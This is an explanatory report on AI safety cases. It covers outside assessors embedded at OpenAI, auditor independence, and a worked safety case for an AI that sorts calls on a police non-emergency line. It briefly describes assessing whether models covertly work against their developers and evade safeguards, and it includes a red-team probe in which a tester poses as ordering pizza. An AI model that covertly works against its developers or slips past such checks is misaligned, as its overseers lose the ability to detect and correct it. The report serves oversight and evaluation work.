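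The developer's evidence can also fail to reach the deployer, or no longer apply to the deployed system. The developer may keep its test results confidential, the supplier may add instructions that change the model's behaviour, and either of them may switch to a new version. In the NHS, most software deployments have no supplier's safety case on record.

A deployer should therefore use its contract to ask for the exact model version, the known failures that matter for its use, and notice of any change. It should also ask what would invalidate the developer's safety justification. OpenAI already promises to record those conditions, so passing them on should take little extra work. A deployer that can't get this information should rely on controls it can test itself, such as giving the bank's chatbot no access to the system that waives fees.

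### Laws and voluntary agreements

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee is separate from management but is part of the organisation whose model is under review.

Laws are only beginning to require outside checks. An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would complement SB 813, because developers that can choose their certifier have a reason to look for a lenient one. UK ministers have shown interest in compulsory reporting,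 which would give outsiders more information but not by itself let anyone refuse a model.

Voluntary arrangements have developed faster. OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. American security and standards agencies published separate voluntary guidance on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want independent auditors to assess developers' controls, and senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a training run starts or resumes.

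Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. In late November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that common standards would stop careful companies from losing out to competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That is a good reason for shared rules, but someone other than the developers would still need the power to refuse to let a developer pass a threshold.

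### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company named the first four assessors, whose terms vary.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to |
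| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

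Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says the assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

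Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they meet. It is reasonable for OpenAI to check visitors for security risks, but choosing whom they meet lets it keep them away from people who disagree with it. The blogger thezvi makes the more serious criticism, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Somebody should check this, because a safety case relies on those commitments.

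Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

Assessors also need enough time. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate one of the summer's incidents. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

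### Keeping auditors independent

OpenAI is not paying Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. A nonprofit with other funding can work on these terms for six weeks, but a law that requires regular audits of every large developer must specify who pays for them. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that reports a serious problem may lose its next contract.

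Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution.

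A state could do much the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from a register. There may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment, but the state could still choose the auditors and set their payment before anyone knows the audit's result.

Auditors can also have other interests in a developer. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Auditors should disclose any such approach, sell the developer no other services, and observe a cooling-off period before taking a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

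Control over publication matters as much as payment. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the assessors' right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the board's safety committee. These protections are useful, and a law could require that a regulator also receive the full report, under confidentiality rules like California's for robotaxi safety cases.

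An audit of AI is harder to repeat than a measurement at a factory chimney, which a second person can take again. A regulator could instead plant known faults in a copy of the training records and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor found only 6 of 20, its failure to find problems in the real records would be weak evidence that there were none.

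## Writing a first safety case: a worked example from emergency call handling

A call centre has to find out for itself whether its chatbot will recognise a stroke when the caller is calm and vague, because the AI developer's test results can't show this. The centre has probably never written a safety case. Emergency call handling is a good subject for a first one, because one kind of mistake matters far more than the others and the centre can count it.

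### AI on the non-emergency line

In many American centres, the same staff answer 911 emergency calls and a separate non-emergency line, so a call about a barking dog occupies someone who could be answering 911. The San Diego County sheriff put AI on the non-emergency line in March 2026. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that the AI asks callers what they need, routes the calls it understands and queues the rest for a dispatcher. In the first week, it kept almost 20% of calls away from dispatchers. On one day that month, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds a year earlier.

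The technology is spreading quickly. FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reports that 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centres already use it. The Salt Lake Valley centre plans to start on 4 December 2026, with a system its director calls "very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency (KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* reports that AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls in Norfolk, Virginia.

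Centres have prepared differently. Dispatchers in Sparks, Nevada, helped write the rules for transferring calls, and the department tested those rules for four months (Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*). Anoka County, Minnesota, planned about two weeks of trial runs, and its dispatchers check the AI's transcripts (FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*).

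Most of these centres do not use AI on 911 calls themselves. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026) describes an exception, a system the city was testing in July 2026 for surges of 911 calls about one incident. The AI asks whether the caller is reporting that incident, gives information to those who say yes and transfers the others to a person. A caller who truthfully says yes might be the only one who has seen a second car in the ditch, and might not reach a person to report it.

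These centres have mostly given reporters figures about workload, but a safety case needs the number of emergencies that the AI failed to pass on.

### Results from trials

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven developed a new model, but none of those tested it on independent data, such as data from another dispatch centre. Only two were randomised trials, and both tested AI that advises staff rather than AI that answers calls by itself.

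*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen. The software detected 85% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But showing its alerts to dispatchers did not clearly improve their recognition. Among arrests the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. More than four in five alerts were false, which may have taught staff to ignore them. The software was also unavailable for about a quarter of the calls.

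The other trial, in Sweden, covered cases where several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, found that dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with a model's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Using a different random seed in the step that fills in missing data can make the result statistically insignificant.

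In the review by Lee, Kim and Chang, one model was more accurate overall than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) but underestimated urgency in more cases (8.1% against 6.7%). A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise higher accuracy to a centre choosing a product, even if the product underestimated urgency more often than the centre's staff did.

### The use, its limits and the hazards

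The rest of this section uses an invented call centre with invented figures. Its non-emergency line takes 100,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 (2%) are true emergencies from people who chose the wrong number or didn't realise how serious the problem was. The centre wants a model to answer the line, put possible emergencies straight through to a dispatcher and place all other calls in a slow queue, from which clerks ring callers back within an hour.

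The team begins by writing down what the model will be used for and the limits on that use. The model sorts English and Spanish calls to this one number. It does not answer 911, give advice or close a call. If it detects another language, it transfers the caller. The shift supervisor switches it off during a major incident.

These limits already remove some hazards. Norfolk's system answers questions about whether people need to evacuate before a storm, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). A wrong answer to "routine" questions like these could be fatal, so the invented centre has human staff answer them all.

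Dispatchers help to write the hazard log, since they know which callers are easy to misjudge.

| Hazard | Possible causes | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency goes to the slow queue | Calm caller, strong accent, vital symptom mentioned late | Transfer if in doubt; let callers ask for a person |
| A caller gets worse while waiting | The problem seemed minor at first | Text message telling the caller when to ring 911 |
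| The model stops working | Network or supplier failure | Phone system sends every call to dispatchers |
| Dispatchers get too many routine calls | The model transfers too readily | Weekly count, with an adjustable threshold |
| The caller hangs up on the model | Panic, confusion or distrust | Clerks ring back |

Some of these causes have occurred in practice. Researchers who examined the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software missed often found misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers.

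Reducing the first hazard tends to increase the fourth, and vice versa. A model that transferred every call would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless. If the model transfers 1,990 of the 2,000 emergencies and 5% of the routine calls, dispatchers will receive 6,890 calls, about 29% of them real emergencies. The team has to check that dispatchers still treat every transfer as urgent.

### Present staff as the comparator

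To judge the model, the centre needs to know how well its dispatchers do the same job. It compares last year's calls with later 911 calls and ambulance records, and finds that dispatchers failed to recognise 10 of the 2,000 emergencies. The centre adopts this miss rate of 0.5% as the limit for the model.

Ten is a small count, so the dispatchers' true average could be between about 5 and 18 missed emergencies a year, at 95% confidence. Matching the dispatchers' average also doesn't make ten missed emergencies acceptable. If a cheap change would prevent some of them, the centre should make that change whether a dispatcher or an AI answers the phone.

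The safety case has to measure waiting time and limit missed emergencies separately, because the average wait can fall while more emergencies are missed. At present, a caller with an emergency waits about three minutes for a dispatcher, and a caller whose emergency the dispatcher misses waits an hour for help. These waits total about 6,600 minutes a year. Suppose the model connects recognised emergencies in 30 seconds but misses 20 a year instead of 10. The total falls to about 2,200 minutes, and the centre could report that emergency callers now wait a third as long on average, although twice as many of them wait an hour.

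### Claims and evidence

The top claim is "While the model sorts calls to this line within its stated limits, callers with emergencies are at no greater risk than when dispatchers answered every call." The team divides it into four smaller claims and writes its own doubts beside them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than 0.5% of emergencies | Test on at least 598 emergency calls | The test may leave out the hardest calls |
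| Dispatchers answer transfers within 30 seconds | Phone logs from a trial | The trial included no major incident |
| Clerks ring back within an hour | Callback logs | Some callers won't pick up |
| Calls reach dispatchers if the model fails | Monthly switch-off test | The model might slow down without failing |

By the formula for clean trials, 598 emergency calls without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.5%. Only one call in 50 is an emergency, so the centre would need about 29,900 calls, or 109 days of traffic, to collect that many.

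The centre could test the model on recordings of 598 past emergencies in a day or two, which is quicker than a live trial and good for rejecting a bad model early. But the callers in those recordings were answering a dispatcher's questions, and the model might have asked different ones. To support the claim, the centre therefore runs a live trial. The model questions callers while they would otherwise be on hold and records its decision, but every call stays in the queue for a dispatcher, so the trial doesn't make anyone wait longer.

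Requiring no misses is harsh. A model that misses one emergency in 1,000, five times better than the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 598 emergencies without a miss. The centre could instead allow one miss in about 950 emergencies. This gives the same confidence, and the better model would pass about 75% of the time, but the trial would take nearly six months. The centre has to choose between the two before it starts. If it plans for 598 and extends the trial to 950 after seeing a miss, a bad model gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

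The overall result also proves little about small groups of callers. If 60 of the 598 callers speak limited English and the model misses none of them, the true miss rate for that group could still be about 5%. The centre can search its archive for more such calls, or have the model transfer these callers automatically until there is better evidence.

### An outsider attacks the argument

The centre asks an experienced dispatcher from a neighbouring county to spend several days trying to prove the safety case wrong. She has no stake in the project, and she reports directly to the official who will approve or refuse it.

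She first asks who decided which calls in the trial were emergencies. The centre's own dispatchers did, so an emergency that both the dispatcher and the model missed would count as a routine call that the model had sorted correctly. The team has to check the trial calls against later 911 calls and ambulance records, as it did when it measured the dispatchers' miss rate.

She then notices that the hazard log includes callers who hang up on the model, but no sub-claim covers them. The trial left them out because they never finish describing the problem. The team adds a claim that clerks ring them back within five minutes, and starts measuring whether this happens.

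Finally, she phones the line herself and pretends to order a pizza, as someone might if an attacker were in the room. The model puts her in the slow queue. The supplier offers to retrain it, but that would mean repeating the trial. Instead, the team adds a rule outside the model that transfers anyone who tries to order food. The rule can only send more calls to dispatchers, so it can't increase the number of missed emergencies, and the trial result still holds. The team only has to check that the rule doesn't cause too many transfers.

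### When to switch the model off

The centre investigates every missed emergency and pauses the model after three in one calendar month. If the true average is still ten a year, chance alone will trigger a pause about once every 19 months, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the average has risen to 40 a year, the rule has about a 65% chance of pausing the model in any given month. Any shift supervisor can also switch the model off at once if transfers fail, if dispatchers can't keep up, or if the supplier changes the version without notice.

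The rule works only if the centre finds out about missed emergencies. Clerks will discover most of them when they ring callers back. If nobody answers, the clerk can't tell whether the caller has solved the problem or is unconscious. If 5% of callbacks go unanswered, that is about 13 a day, few enough for a clerk to check each number against the dispatch log.

Switching off the AI also requires enough dispatchers to answer every call without it. Norfolk's 911 manager told WVTF that the AI is not meant to replace staff. The invented centre's safety case has to set a minimum number of dispatchers, or a later manager may leave vacancies unfilled because the model seems to be working well.

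### The supplier updates the model

Six months after launch, the supplier announces a new version. The centre checks whether each item of its evidence was about the model or about everything around it.

| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Live trial of the miss rate | Lapses |
| Recorded emergency calls | The recordings survive, but the centre must play them again |
| Six months of missed-emergency records | Lapse as evidence for the new version, but survive as a comparison |
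| Dispatchers' own miss rate | Survives while staff and callers stay similar |
| Callback and answering times | Survive unless the new version transfers more calls |
| Switch-off test | Survives if the phone connection is unchanged, and is easy to repeat |
| Hazard log | Survives, with a review for new features |
| Outsider's report | Her questions survive, but the team must check the answers again |

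Repeating the full trial for each new version may be impossible. If the supplier issues one every month, a 109-day trial will not finish before the next arrives. The centre can instead run the old and new versions on the same recorded calls and listen only to the calls on which they disagree. Any emergency that the new version misses is either one that the old version also missed or one of these disagreements. If the versions disagree on 300 of 29,900 calls, at three minutes a call, staff need 15 hours to find every new miss, compared with about 1,500 hours to listen to all the calls. The centre still needs a short live trial, because the new version may ask different questions from those in the recordings.

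The Swedish trial shows one way to manage updates. Spangler and colleagues had a committee monitor whether the model's scores still matched patients' condition. They retrained the model once when its performance seemed to be slipping and again when a second site joined, so the published result covers three versions of the model together.

### The BIG argument

The example borrows from two published methods. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the broader one. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The method links four arguments, which address whether the use is ethically acceptable, whether the whole system is safe, whether a model trained for a particular purpose does what that safety requires, and whether a general-purpose model has dangerous abilities or weak safeguards.

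The invented centre has concentrated on the system and the model. The ethics argument would also cover who benefits and who bears the risk. If most callers get through faster but people with strong accents are missed more often, the average improvement doesn't justify using the system this way. Habli and colleagues would expect the centre to show that no group bears the risk without getting any of the benefit.

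They also recommend studying how people really do a job before automating any of it. In intensive care, the rules may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency nurses sometimes give it first. Similarly, a dispatcher may notice that a regular caller sounds more confused than usual, although this isn't part of any procedure.

The closest of their examples to call handling is a satellite that detects wildfires. As in call handling, the two main hazards are that the emergency services miss a real fire or go to a false one. The safety requirements are that the system identifies at least 95% of the active fires it observes and raises no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

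In another example, a hazard led researchers to change a model's design. They found that the model, which recommended drug doses for sepsis, would have changed the dose suddenly in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After they adjusted its training to discourage this, the rate fell to 8%, still more than double the clinicians' rate. This improvement was measured on past patient records. The examples come from different systems, so none tests the BIG argument as a whole. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on AI systems in actual use.

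### Templates for AI safety cases

The second method is a set of reusable templates by researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and a colleague in Canada. For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, and combined these into four patterns for common problems: hazards that appear only during testing, the lack of a correct answer to compare with, models that keep changing, and thresholds that may conflict.

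The patterns would be useful to a team with no experience of safety cases because they supply the questions the team needs to answer. The comparison pattern requires the team to justify its comparator, and the pattern for changing models requires version records, a way to return to the old version and limits on performance.

The update pattern's rule of accepting a new version if safety tests show "no statistically significant degradation" would be risky for the call centre. Suppose the old version missed none of the 598 recorded emergencies and the new one missed five. That difference is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, but five misses in 598 would mean about 17 missed emergencies a year. The centre should keep its fixed limit of 0.5%.

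Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried their approach on a pilot system for assessing bids for government contracts, in which AI replaced one of two human reviewers. In 200 synthetic cases, the AI and a person were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. They conclude that the new arrangement is no worse, but the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case in 200, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The trial shows that a team can fill in the template, but not that the resulting safety case would reveal a bad system.

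### Cost and proportion

Anoka County pays $60,000 a year for its AI dispatcher, according to CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*. A safety case could easily cost more. Paying someone $40 an hour to listen to all 29,900 calls in the trial would alone cost about $60,000. The invented centre avoids most of this cost by having dispatchers classify calls as they answer them and by checking the records of later emergencies.

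A small centre that takes 5,000 calls a year would need about six years to find 598 emergencies. It could share evidence with other centres that use the same product, and the 24 centres in Utah would be a sensible place to start. A shared template needs some blanks that only local measurements can fill, such as how quickly dispatchers answer transfers, because otherwise centres will just change the name and file it.

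The length of a safety case should depend on what can go wrong. Habli and colleagues expect more detail when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain. If a chatbot on the county's website only gives office opening hours, one page might be enough to state its purpose, the worst plausible result, why that result is acceptable and who can turn the chatbot off. Before settling on one page, the team should still test how the chatbot responds to a question about chest pain.

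### Contracts and insurance

When no regulator asks for a safety case, the buyer can ask for one. San Diego County wanted a tool that could recognise when a call belonged in the emergency queue, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. A contract could set a maximum rate of missed emergencies and require a test against it before the final payment. The contract should also give the call centre the right to keep the old version while testing a new one, and access to call records after an incident.

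The NHS found that a right to ask for the supplier's evidence isn't enough if buyers don't use it. Researchers could compare products bought through the NHS route that requires the documents with similar products bought elsewhere, to see whether the requirement led to better documents and fewer incidents.

Insurers might also insist on a safety case. Policing offers a close precedent. The legal scholar John Rappaport found in 2017 that companies insuring American police departments review their policies, offer training and sometimes threaten to withdraw cover. He relied heavily on interviews, so his work is better evidence of what insurers do than of how much harm they prevent. Insurers may put less pressure on emergency call centres, because many American states limit lawsuits over call-handling mistakes, and an insurer that rarely has to pay for a missed emergency has little reason to check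 how often the model misses one.
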